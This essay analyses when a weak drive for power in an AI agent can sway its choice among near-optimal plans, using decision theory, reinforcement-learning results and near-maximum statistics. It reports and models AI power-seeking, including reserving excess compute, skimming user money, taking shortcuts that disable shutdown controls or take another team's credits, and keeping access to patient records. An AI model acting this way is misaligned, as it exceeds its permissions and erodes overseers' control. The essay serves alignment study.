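# Whether greater capability enlarges the set of near-optimal plans an agent chooses among

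## Background: a main goal, a weak drive and a choice of plans

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses among plans according to how well they serve some goal. Most formal work gives the agent a single goal, but actual agents, human or artificial, usually have a main goal and some weaker drives. A drive too weak to override the main goal can still settle the choice when several plans serve that goal about equally well. How often this happens depends on what the agent can do and how well it can tell its options apart. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, worry in particular about an agent that has a weak drive for power (money, computing resources, access to systems, the ability to avoid a shutdown) and keeps getting more capable. They disagree about whether the drive then matters more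 or less.

### The main objective and the weak drive

Call a complete course of action a plan. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a plan corresponds to a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state it might reach. The agent ranks plans chiefly by a main objective U, a function that gives each plan a number. It also has a weak drive P, a second function with a small positive weight λ, so the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

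U + λP.

With weight λ on P, the agent will give up at most λ units of U for each extra unit of P. A tie-breaker is weaker. It decides only between plans with exactly equal U, so an agent with only a tie-breaker for power will give up no U to get it.

Let U* be the highest value of U that any available plan reaches, and let the tolerance ε be the loss in U that still counts as near-optimal. The near-optimal set contains every available plan x that comes within ε of the best:

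N(ε) = { x : U(x) ≥ U* − ε }.

The room that the weak drive has is the most P can gain inside this set, measured from its level at the plan that is best for U:

room(ε) = (highest P in N(ε)) − (P at the plan best for U).

More near-optimal plans don't necessarily give more room, because room depends on how much the plans differ in the power they bring. A thousand near-optimal plans offer no room if they all bring the same amount of power, but two offer plenty if one brings much more than the other.

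Engineers build agents with a similar structure on purpose. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a car that can drive itself on some roads and a driver who wants a short trip with little manual driving. Their planner puts one objective first and allows some "slack", a small loss on that objective, to do better on the next. Suppose the quickest route takes 40 minutes, 30 of them at the wheel, and another takes 42 minutes, 10 of them at the wheel. With two minutes of slack, the planner picks the slower route, and the room is 20 minutes of manual driving saved. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the corresponding set for agents that learn as every policy within ε of the best on the first reward. The agent then maximises the second reward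 among those policies.

Small losses add up over a long plan. If the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step and accepts a loss of up to τ at every step, the total loss can reach τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per step permits a total loss of 1. This is why ε has to refer to complete plans.

Giving an agent slack also differs from giving P a weight. Wray and colleagues prove that the best policy under slack may be one that no weighted sum of the objectives would select. An agent with slack will give up as much U as its slack allows for a trivial gain in P if no larger gain is available. An agent that maximises U + λP accepts a loss in U only if the weighted gain in P makes up for it.

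### Why a trained system might like power

An AI system could acquire a drive for power that nobody designed into it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that ordinary training might produce one. People train AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, and training strengthens whatever circuits lead to completed tasks. Many tasks go better with more money, more computing resources or wider permissions. The system will therefore often complete a task by getting these things first, and training will strengthen the circuits that get them, across tasks that otherwise have little in common. Turner concludes that such circuits may come to favour power for the system's own sake, so that the system would seek power even when it doesn't help with the task. Turner has described this last step as likely and, in a more cautious version, as having a decent chance of being true.

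In its weak form, the result would look more like a statistical bias than a scheme. Turner's examples include an agent that reserves a bit more computing time than its experiments need, "just in case", and one that skims a little of the money it earns for its user. Turner compares this to flattery in chatbots. Human raters tend to approve of answers that echo their own beliefs, so training that rewards approval may teach a model to flatter even when it helps nobody.

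A liking of this kind differs from instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for a very wide range of final goals. Power sought as a means already counts in U. If extra access helps the agent finish its task, a plan that secures it gets a higher task score. P covers only the liking that remains after everything the power is useful for has been counted in U. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems about power as a means for optimal agents, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends them to less than optimal ones.

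Turner's "just in case" purchases may need no explanation beyond ordinary prudence. A good agent keeps some savings, buys a little spare capacity and adds checks to its code, much as people buy insurance, even if it can't say when it will need them. Turner replies that the agent gets power without a larger plan for using it. The two accounts predict different behaviour only where more power cannot help with the task, and such cases are hard to identify with certainty in an unpredictable world.

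Evidence on the mechanism is thin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in one or two stages to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. When the goals of both stages shared a feature, such as the same shape, agents trained in both stages valued that feature more than agents that had met it only in the second. Values from the first stage also persisted through the second, even where the new goal lacked the feature. Turner's argument implies much the same for power, if many training tasks have power in common. But the shape in these mazes was a feature of the goal object, whereas power is a means of reaching a goal, and training may well affect the two differently.

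*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to the behaviour in question. It tested ten language models on realistic computing jobs, each with an official route and a shortcut, such as moving credits out of another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. When the rules permitted the shortcut, they took it in about 8 per cent of runs where it helped with the job and about half a per cent of runs where it was useless. This fits seeking power as a means much better than seeking it for its own sake. But the benchmark records actions, not motives, and a drive that matters only between near-equal plans could go undetected if the useless shortcut takes even a few extra steps. Turner's claim therefore remains an argument, with some suggestive evidence from toy settings for one of its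 steps.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a different doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Agents have several goals at once, so an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. This is a strong objection to predictions that an agent will sacrifice a great deal for power. It has less force against a weak drive, which affects the agent's choice only when there is little to sacrifice. Yet if the agent's scruples are part of U, plans that violate them score badly and drop out of the near-optimal set, and the drive can lead the agent to only as much power as the remaining plans provide. Thorstad also insists on asking how much power an agent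 would pursue, since wanting a monthly salary is very different from wanting control over humanity. Room measures that amount for a weak drive.

### More good plans, or fewer real ties

People who expect greater capability to give a weak drive more influence argue from the number of good plans available. A limited agent may know one decent way to do its job, while a more capable agent finds fifty that do nearly as well. These plans will differ in ways that U ignores, including how much power they leave the agent. The more such plans there are, the more likely it is that one of them serves P well while barely reducing U.

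Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, considers an AI system that could take over the world very easily and by a great many routes. The system may have inhibitions about what it would have to do along the way, but Carlsmith thinks it can probably find some routes that are compatible with them, so they hardly restrain it. The inhibitions play the part of P here, since the system can satisfy them with little loss to its main goal. Having many plans to choose from makes it easier to satisfy any weak consideration, whether that is a decent one or a liking for power. Carlsmith confines the point to systems with an overwhelming advantage over the rest of civilisation, and thinks the incentives are much harder to judge without one.

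The opposing argument begins with the observation that plans often seem about equally good only because the agent can't estimate their value precisely. If an agent can estimate value only to the nearest ten points, two plans may look equal to it, while an agent that can estimate to the nearest hundredth sees that one is better and takes it. This matters only if real differences in value exist nearly everywhere. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that they would for a powerful optimiser. He imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun in solar collectors and asks whether it would leave a gap for the light that falls on Earth. The gap would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky expects it to refuse even that, because it would probably have at least one goal that a little more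 energy always serves slightly better. On this view, a consideration that the agent does not care about would never decide which plan it chooses.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), provides a mathematical counterpart. For a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two distinct patterns of behaviour tie exactly for best is zero. But the thesis also notes that many reward functions may have several near-optimal patterns if any tolerance is allowed, however small.

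The argument from fewer ties applies if the agent has only a tie-breaker for power, which has nothing to decide once exact ties disappear. But a drive with a positive weight can affect the choice without exact ties, because the agent will accept a slightly worse result on its main goal to get P. Yudkowsky in effect grants this when his essay compares the superintelligence to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who will not give a stranger $77 of his $170 billion but could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to. Even a slight desire for the cookie would be enough, because $77 is such a small part of his wealth.

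### Reach and discrimination

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability". On Carlsmith's description, a planning agent searches over plans, chooses between them by some criteria and carries out its choice. An agent can get better at searching without getting better at choosing. Reach is the ability to find and carry out more plans, and discrimination is the ability to estimate the value of plans with less error. A chess program gains reach when it considers more candidate moves, and discrimination when its programmers improve the way it scores positions. People who expect greater capability to leave more room for the weak drive tend to have reach in mind, and people who expect less room tend to have discrimination in mind, so some of them may not be contradicting each other.

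As an agent gets better at comparing plans, it loses its apparent indifference, where one of two plans is better for U but the agent cannot tell which. It remains genuinely indifferent, as far as U is concerned, between plans that are equally good for U. For example, if U depends only on whether a report arrives by Friday, delivery on Wednesday and delivery on Thursday are equally good for U, however closely the agent compares them.

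Tolerances in working software also arise for two reasons. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) recommends a tolerance margin partly to guard against unfinished learning. An agent whose estimates have not yet settled may score two nearly equivalent actions at 0.999 and 0.998, and a strict rule would wrongly discard the second. This reason for a margin fades as the estimates improve. The driver of the semi-autonomous car, however, thinks a more restful trip is worth two extra minutes, and a better estimate of travel time will not change that. A weak drive with a positive weight is like the driver's preference, while an agent that only seems to have such a drive, because it cannot tell how much its choices set back its main goal, is like the half-trained learner.

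### Four ways to deliver a report

Suppose an agent must deliver a report and has four possible plans. U is the task score, and P is the amount of extra access to files, accounts and machines that the agent keeps after delivering the report. This extra access adds nothing to the score.

| Plan | Task score U | Extra access kept P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 |
| B | 89.8 | 6 |
| C | 89 | 10 |
| D | 80 | 10 |

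An agent that cared only about the task would choose A. Whether a slight liking for access moves it to B or C depends on the weight of that liking. If the agent becomes more capable, it may notice B and C only because of its greater reach, and its greater discrimination may let it tell that B really is 0.2 points worse than A. The question is whether it ends up keeping more access or less.

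## How much a small weight can change the choice

An agent that uses access only to break ties delivers the report by plan A, since no two of the four plans have the same task score. It would still choose A if B scored 89.9999 and left it with a thousand times as much access as before. An agent that maximises U + λP would switch to B in that case, even if the weight λ were one in a million. How far a weighted drive moves the choice depends on the weight and on how much the plans differ in U and in P.

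### The most the drive can cost

Let a be the plan that is best for U, and b the plan the agent chooses. Since the agent maximises U + λP, b must do at least as well as a on that sum:

U(b) + λP(b) ≥ U(a) + λP(a), and therefore U(a) − U(b) ≤ λ(P(b) − P(a)) ≤ λR.

R is the range of P, the difference between its highest and lowest values among the available plans. The drive can lower the main objective's score by at most λR. In the delivery example, P runs from 1 to 10, so R is 9, and a drive with a weight of 0.02 can lower the task score by at most 0.18 points. The λR limit holds for any number of plans and any shape of U. The chosen plan therefore always lies in the near-optimal set with tolerance λR, so the drive can raise P by no more than the room at that tolerance.

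The guarantee depends on the limit on P. If a new plan offered 10,000 units of access, the same weight of 0.02 could lead the agent to give up as many as 200 points on the task, more than the whole task is worth. Whether a drive is weak therefore depends on λR, not on λ alone. The value of λ also depends on the units used for P. Counting access in single files instead of folders makes P larger, so λ has to be smaller to describe the same agent.

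### The weight at which one plan replaces another

Suppose plan a is better for U and plan b is better for P. The agent is indifferent between them when U(a) + λP(a) = U(b) + λP(b), which gives the switching weight:

λ = (U(a) − U(b)) / (P(b) − P(a)).

Below this weight the agent prefers a, and above it b. Going from A to B costs 0.2 points of task score and brings 5 more units of access, so B replaces A at a weight of 0.2/5 = 0.04. Going from B to C costs 0.8 points and brings 4 units, so C replaces B at 0.8/4 = 0.2. No weight ever selects D, which brings the same access as C and scores worse on the task. The combined values at three weights look like this:

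| Weight λ | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90.02 | 89.92 | 89.2 | 80.2 | A |
| 0.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 90 | 81 | B |
| 0.3 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 92 | 83 | C |

A drive for access with a weight of 0.02 doesn't change which of these four plans the agent chooses, so nobody could detect the drive by watching it choose among them. Raising the weight to just over 0.04 makes the agent keep six times as much access.

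The agent can also skip a plan as the weight rises. If B scored 89.3 instead of 89.8, the agent would switch directly from A to C at a weight of 1/9, or about 0.11, and would not choose B at any weight. An agent with slack would still choose B with a tolerance of 0.7 points.

### When a small weight only breaks ties

Suppose the set of plans is finite, and let δ be the gap in U between an optimal plan and the best suboptimal one. If λR is smaller than δ, the drive can't make up for the loss in U from choosing any suboptimal plan. The agent then chooses a plan that is exactly best for U and, if there are several, the one with the most P, so a drive with a small enough weight only breaks ties. In the delivery example δ is 0.2 and R is 9, so any weight below about 0.022 is certain to be harmless. The true threshold is 0.04, because the plan that loses the least U doesn't bring the largest possible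 gain in access.

Using this guarantee requires knowing the gap. Skalse and colleagues ran into this problem when proving that their learning algorithms for ranked objectives end up with the right policy, because the proof requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. They call this condition quite strong, since designers generally cannot work out that difference in advance. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, and without ties the second objective would never affect the choice. In practice, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference.

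Discounting is a well-studied example of a small weight. An agent that discounts the future slightly has a mild preference for getting its reward sooner, and this preference gets milder as the discount factor γ approaches 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the classical result that, in finite problems, the possible discount factors split into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy, much as the weights in the delivery example split at 0.04 and 0.2. The best policies in the last segment, next to 1, are called Blackwell optimal.

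Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to language models that solve mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the successful attempts, the value of a policy for γ close to 1 is approximately

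p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

Here accuracy is the main objective and brevity is the weak drive, with weight 1 − γ. Ayoub and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts. If γ is too low, the agent may prefer a quicker method that fails more often. Suppose one policy always reaches its goal, in three or four steps with equal probability, while another takes two steps but succeeds only nine times in ten. The reliable policy is better only when γ is above about 0.93.

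In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average answer from Qwen2.5 7B shrank from 218 tokens to 170 while accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. Llama 3 8B's answers became 13 per cent shorter while accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent. These results depend partly on how the researchers chose the discount. They tried several and reported the one that gave the shortest answers among those that had not lowered accuracy in training. With heavier discounting, a smaller model's answers kept getting shorter, but its accuracy could fall. The results show that policies of nearly equal accuracy can produce answers that differ in length by a fifth, and that a small weight is enough to find the policies with shorter answers. In practice, people find the safe weight by trial and error.

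In theory, the safe weight may be extremely small. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies how close to 1 the discount factor γ has to be. It cites earlier constructions with n states and random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) must reach the order of 2 to the power n/3. With 60 states that is about a million, so γ would have to lie within roughly a millionth of 1. These are worst cases, and an ordinary problem of the same size may allow a γ much further from 1. However, the paper's bounds depend on restricting how finely rewards and probabilities may vary. Without such a restriction, two plans can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so no weight is small enough for every problem of a given size. A drive that only breaks ties in one setting may therefore change the choice between unequal plans in another,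 even at the same weight.

### Choices that vary smoothly

Many choices are a matter of degree, such as how much computing time to reserve or how large a cash reserve to keep. Let x be the distance from the amount that is best for U, and suppose that

U = U* − ½kx² and P = gx.

The number k measures how sharply U falls on either side of its peak, and g how much P rises with each unit of x. The agent maximises −½kx² + λgx. Setting the derivative to zero gives −kx + λg = 0, so the agent moves to

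x = λg/k.

The agent gains gx = λg²/k of P and loses ½kx² = λ²g²/(2k) of U. With k = g = 1 and λ = 0.01, it gains 0.01 of P and loses 0.00005 of U. If the weight λ is ten times smaller, the gain is ten times smaller but the loss is a hundred times smaller. Economists and mathematicians call the gain first-order, because it is proportional to λ, and the loss second-order, because it is proportional to λ².

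This happens because U is flat at its peak, so a tiny step away from the best amount barely lowers U, while P rises at its full rate. Any positive weight therefore changes the choice, whereas in the finite case, any weight below the threshold leaves it unchanged. The flat peak also makes room shrink slowly as the tolerance shrinks. A tolerance of ε allows the agent to move by √(2ε/k), so reducing the tolerance to a hundredth of its size reduces the room only to a tenth.

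The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of business cycles around this difference in 1985. If a firm has set its most profitable price and leaves it unchanged when demand shifts a little, the profit it loses is second-order, so Akerlof and Yellen called such behaviour near-rational. But if many firms do the same, total output and employment change by a first-order amount. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the argument to competitive markets, where standard theory predicts that a change in demand will change prices but not output. If some firms follow a near-rational rule, such as hiring and producing more whenever demand rises, output also changes.

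The argument requires U to have a smooth peak with room to move on both sides. If U instead falls at a constant rate c from the first step, so that U = U* − c|x|, the drive has no effect until λg exceeds c, just as in a finite set. Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which encloses the Sun, faces this kind of choice. It loses energy in proportion to the light it lets through, starting with the first ray, so a liking for a sunlit Earth would have to outweigh that rate of loss. Yes-or-no choices also have no flat peak. An agent either disables a shutdown control or leaves it alone, and if its main objective penalizes disabling it, a weak drive has to outweigh the whole penalty at once. When losses are second-order, a weak drive can easily lead an agent to take slightly too much of something, but it can much less easily cause a single drastic step.

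### Many details at once

A complicated plan has many adjustable details. Suppose there are n of them, each with its own best setting, and suppose that their costs and gains simply add up. The agent then shifts every detail by λg/k, and both totals grow with n:

gain in P = nλg²/k, and loss in U = nλ²g²/2k.

With k = g = 1 and λ = 0.01, adjusting one detail raises P by 0.01 and lowers U by 0.00005. Adjusting ten thousand details raises P by 100 and lowers U by only 0.5, and no single adjustment would attract attention.

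The agent can also gain more P from the same total loss by spreading it over many details. If the agent may lose half a point in total and can adjust only one detail, it can move that detail by 1 and gain 1 unit of P. If it spreads the same half point over 10,000 details, it can move each by 0.01 and gain 100 units. In general, spreading a tolerance of ε evenly over n details lets the agent gain g√(2nε/k), so for a fixed tolerance the gain grows with the square root of the number of details.

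Turner's example of an agent reserving computing time fits this pattern well. The agent reserves slightly more time than its experiments need, which hardly matters once but adds up to a lot of spare computing time over ten thousand reservations.

The assumption that the details are independent does a great deal of work, though. Suppose all the reservations come out of one budget, and U depends only on how far the total departs from its best level:

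U = U* − ½(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)².

The agent then shifts the total by 0.01 and gains 0.01 of P, whether it has one reservation to adjust or ten thousand. The gains may also fail to add up, since ten thousand permissions to read the same folder are worth no more than one. How much a weak drive can gain from small adjustments therefore depends on how many of them are separate in both respects, which the algebra doesn't determine for an actual agent.

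### A smaller share can come with more room

When plans have many details, the near-optimal set can shrink by one measure and grow by another. In a simple example, each plan is a point with d coordinates, one for the setting of each detail, and the available plans fill a ball of radius 1. The best plan for U is at the centre, and U falls with distance from it. Plans within 0.1 of the centre count as near-optimal. P is the sum of a plan's coordinates.

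The near-optimal plans make up a fraction 0.1^d of all plans, because the volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The room is 0.1√d, which the agent reaches by moving every coordinate by 0.1/√d in the direction that raises P. This takes it 0.1 from the centre and adds d × 0.1/√d = 0.1√d to the sum.

| Number of details d | Near-optimal share of all plans | Room for P |
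|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 to the power −100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 to the power −10,000 | 10 |

As plans get more complicated, the share of them that is near-optimal becomes vanishingly small, but the room grows, so a weak drive has more to gain. The share is the probability that a plan drawn at random is near-optimal, so it matters a great deal to an agent that finds its plans by random guessing. An agent that can work its way towards the best plan and then adjust it doesn't depend on luck, and the room is how much P it can gain while staying close to the best plan.

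Room grows with d in absolute terms, but it is always a tenth of √d, the most that P can rise above its value at the centre anywhere in the ball. If P depended on a single coordinate, the room would stay at 0.1 however many details there were. A claim that a more capable agent has a "larger" near-optimal set therefore needs to specify the measure. Room is the relevant measure for the influence of a weak drive, and it should be measured in absolute terms if the concern is how much power the agent ends up with.

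### Shorter steps and the action gap

A version of the same arithmetic creates an engineering problem in reinforcement learning, because in many tasks the agent acts many times and no single action matters much. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the action gap as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a situation, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. In one of the paper's test problems, the agent must balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal a kilometre away. The agent acts every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more. Steering slightly wrong for one step has almost no effect on whether the bicycle arrives.

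In *Advantage Updating*, Baird (1993) traced the difficulty to the length of the time step and worked through a simple case. A controller has to bring a number x to zero by choosing its rate of change u, and it incurs a penalty of x² + u² per unit of time. Without discounting and with very short steps, the best choice is u = −x, and an error of size e in u adds about e² times the step length to the total penalty. If the step is 0.0001 and the error is 0.1, one wrong action adds about a millionth. If the controller makes the same error throughout a full unit of time, the 10,000 wrong actions add about 0.01. Halving the step would halve the penalty added by each wrong action and double the number of actions, so the total added would still be about 0.01.

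Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that in smooth problems generally, the effect of one action on total value shrinks in proportion to the time step. They point out that this applies wherever value comes from a large number of small actions. In the limit of continuous time, a single action has no effect on total value, so an agent can't choose between actions by comparing their total values. Baird's remedy was to divide the difference in value by the length of the step. Tallec and colleagues prove that this ratio still carries information about which actions are better, however short the step. In Baird's simulations with noise or short steps, the remedy sped up learning by a factor of more than 100,000.

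Shorter steps need not change anything for a drive with a fixed weight. If continuing an activity for one more step lowers U and raises P in proportion to the step's length, halving the step halves both changes. Their ratio, the switching weight, stays the same, so the agent makes the same overall trade in smaller steps.

A tolerance for each step, by contrast, can permit a much larger total loss when the agent acts more often. The agent in the earlier example has a tolerance of 0.01 per step, which permits a total loss of 1. If it acts a hundred times as often and its designers adjust the discount to match but forget to adjust the tolerance, the permitted total rises to about 100. Nearly every action then falls within the tolerance, and the second objective may determine almost every choice.

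How far repeated losses add up also depends on the task. Bellemare and colleagues describe an agent that can eat cake or abstain, where each helping has a 50% chance of putting it permanently in a bad state. Eating once lowers expected value by ε. Eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), which is less than 2ε for any discount factor γ below 1, because the opportunities soon run out. Losses can add up further in the bicycle task, where the agent has tens of thousands of chances to steer wrongly.

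A weak drive might also respond to differences that don't show up in average values. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compare the full distributions of returns that different actions might lead to. They prove that in some problems with random dynamics, the gap between these distributions shrinks only with the square root of the time step. With a step of 0.0001, the gap in average value is on the order of 0.0001, while the gap between the distributions is on the order of 0.01. If U is the average return, actions with almost equal U may still differ in a way that affects a drive that responds to risk.

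### Harm that neither objective counts

The bound λR limits only the loss in U. Suppose plan B's extra access includes a hospital's patient records, and neither U nor P accounts for the patients' privacy. The agent gives up 0.2 points of task score by choosing B, whether the records cover ten patients or ten million. If the plans tied exactly in U, even a tie-breaker could lead the agent to expose the records without any loss in U.

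In the smooth case, the mismatch between harm and lost U grows as the drive gets weaker. Suppose each unit of x does h units of harm to outsiders. With k = g = 1, the agent does λh units of harm and loses λ²/2 of U, so the harm per unit of U lost is 2h/λ. That is 200h at a weight of 0.01 and 2,000h at a weight of 0.001. The harm shrinks as the weight falls, but the loss in U shrinks much faster, so it becomes a worse guide to the harm. In Akerlof and Yellen's example, each firm loses a negligible amount of profit, but the resulting changes in employment affect people whose wages enter the firm's calculation only as a cost.

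Including the outsiders' interests in U helps only if U gives them enough weight. If the main objective deducts 0.1 points for exposing the records, plan B scores 89.7 and its switching weight rises from 0.04 to 0.06. An agent with a weight of 0.05 would now stay with A, but one with a weight of 0.07 would still take the records. An overseer watching the task score would also get little warning. In the example with 10,000 details, the agent collects 100 units of P and scores 89.5 instead of 90.

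## Wider search: how many plans fall close to the best

When an agent considers more plans, a weak drive can gain or lose influence, depending on which plans the agent finds. Suppose the agent that has to deliver a report, and likes access with a weight of 0.02, chooses A from plans A to D and keeps 1 unit of access. It then searches further and finds B', which scores 89.95 on the task and leaves it with 6 units. B' scores only 0.05 points less than A and leaves the agent with 5 more units, so the switching weight is 0.01 and the agent takes B'. It then searches further still and finds A', which scores 95 and leaves it with 1 unit.

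| Plans the agent knows | Choice | U + 0.02P | Access kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 90.02 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D, B' | B' | 90.07 | 6 |
| A, B, C, D, B', A' | A' | 95.02 | 1 |

After finding A', the agent keeps as little access as it did at the start. The weight would now have to exceed two thirds, more than thirty times its actual value, before any other plan overtook A', and C would be the first. The drive would affect the choice again only if the agent found another plan with a score close to that of A', such as one that scores 94.95 and leaves the agent with 6 units.

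A longer search finds both new best plans and more plans that score below the best. If plans turn up in random order and no two tie, the plan that comes after the first n has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best so far. An agent that goes from 100 plans to 10,000 can therefore expect to find a new best plan about 4.6 times, and about 4.6 times again between 10,000 and a million. Each new best plan raises the score that other plans must come close to, which can shrink the near-optimal set, while the other plans found can enlarge it. Which effect is larger depends on how far ahead of the others a new best plan tends to be.

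### The expected number of rivals

Statisticians have worked out how many of *n* independent values drawn from the same distribution fall within a distance *a* of the largest (Pakes and Steutel, 1997, *On the number of records near the maximum*). Sabhapandit and Majumdar ask in *Density of near-extreme events* whether the largest value is "lonely at the top". They cite optimisation as one reason to study this, since people often have to settle for near-optimal solutions. For a weak drive, *a* is the tolerance, and every other plan within *a* of the best is an alternative to it.

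Let f(y) be the density of plans at value y, and F(y) the probability that a plan scores below y. A plan with value y lies within a of the best if all the other n − 1 plans score below y + a, which happens with probability F(y + a) to the power n − 1. Averaging this over y, multiplying by n and leaving out the best plan itself gives

expected rivals = n ∫ f(y) F(y + a)ⁿ⁻¹ dy − 1.

Suppose first that the values of n plans are uniform between 0 and 1, and that a plan counts as near-optimal if it falls within a of the best. A plan that scores above 1 − a always counts, because no plan can beat it by more than a, and there are na such plans on average. Plans below 1 − a add 1 − aⁿ to the expected count. Subtracting 1 for the best plan itself leaves na − aⁿ, and Daly (2025) reaches the same figure in *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*. With a tolerance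 of 0.01, an average of 1 other plan falls close to the best when there are 100 plans, and 100 others do when there are 10,000.

If values have no upper limit, the same formula takes a simpler form. Writing M for the value of the best plan,

expected rivals = average of f(M − a)/f(M), minus 1.

The number of rivals therefore depends on how much denser plans are just below the best than at the best itself. If values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the density falls by a factor of e^a over any distance a, wherever M is. The expected number of rivals is then e^a − 1, which is about 0.22 for a tolerance of 0.2 and 1.7 for a tolerance of 1. This number doesn't depend on how many plans the agent considers. If it considers ten times as many, there are ten times as many at every level, but its best plan moves up to a level where plans are ten times rarer.

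The formula for exponential values is very slightly too high when n is finite. Daly gives an exact result for a close relative, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is also exponential:

expected rivals = (n − 1)(e^a − 1)/(n + e^a − 1).

With a tolerance of 1, the average number of rivals is 1.67 for 100 plans and never rises above 1.72. The number varies around this average, following a geometric distribution, as Pakes and Steutel find for all values whose maximum behaves like Gumbel's. For exponential values and a tolerance of a, the best plan has no rival with probability e^(−a), which is 82 per cent when a is 0.2.

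Normally distributed values have a thinner tail. Their density falls more and more steeply, so the ratio f(M − a)/f(M) rises as the best plan improves. For a small tolerance a, the expected number of rivals is about a times M, with both in standard deviations. M grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. The best of 100 plans lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Increasing the search from 100 plans to a million therefore only roughly doubles the expected number of rivals.

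With a heavy tail, where the density falls as a power of y, say as 1/y³, the density hardly changes over a fixed distance a once y is large. The ratio therefore approaches 1, and the expected number of rivals to the best plan approaches zero. *Criteria for Convergence of the Number of Near Maxima for Long Tails* gives conditions under which the number of near-best plans, including the best itself, converges to one.

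Sabhapandit and Majumdar reach the same division by calculating the typical gap between the best and second-best values. This is the gap δ, which determines whether a small weight only breaks ties. If values are normally distributed, the gap shrinks slowly, from about a third of a standard deviation at 100 plans to about a fifth at a million. If they are exponentially distributed, it averages 1 for any number of plans. If their density falls as 1/y³, a hundred times as many plans make the gap ten times wider, so a drive that could overturn the agent's choice among a few plans may be too weak to do so among many.

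### How much the drive gains

Rivals matter to the drive only if they bring more access. Suppose that each plan's access is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units and is independent of its task score. An agent that doesn't care about access would keep 5 units on average. An agent that puts a weight of 0.02 on access will give up at most 0.2 of U, so the table below uses 0.2 as the tolerance. It shows the expected number of rivals and the average access the agent ends up with.

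| Distribution of U | Rivals, 100 plans | Rivals, 1,000,000 plans | Access, 100 plans | Access, 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 20 | 200,000 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Power law, density falling as 1/y³ | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The rows use different units, since 0.2 is a fifth of the whole range in the uniform case and a fifth of a standard deviation in the normal one, so the useful comparison is within each row. With uniform values, a wide search lets the drive secure nearly the maximum access. Most of that gain comes from the first 20 rivals, which raise access from 5 to 8.6 units, while the next 200,000 add only 1.4. With normal values, wider search adds a little access, and with exponential values it adds none.

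In the exponential row, a plan with access P reaches a combined value s if its task score is s − λP, and plans with that score are e^(λP) times as common as plans with score s. The chosen plan's access therefore follows the original distribution weighted by e^(λP), which favours higher P and doesn't depend on n. A wider search still benefits the agent by raising U, but it doesn't change how the agent trades U for P.

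### A tolerance in per cent

The heavy-tailed case changes if the tolerance is a fixed percentage of the best value. Suppose the probability that a plan is worth more than y falls as 1/y^α, and count every plan that reaches at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best. The logarithms of such values have an exponential tail, so a fixed percentage acts like a fixed distance between exponential values. The expected number of rivals settles at

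(1 − ε)^(−α) − 1,

which is about 0.11 for α = 2 and a tolerance of 5 per cent. The best plan then has a rival now and again however many plans the agent considers. Pakes and Steutel prove more generally that the count has a limit for each of the standard types of tail, provided the tolerance changes with n in the right way.

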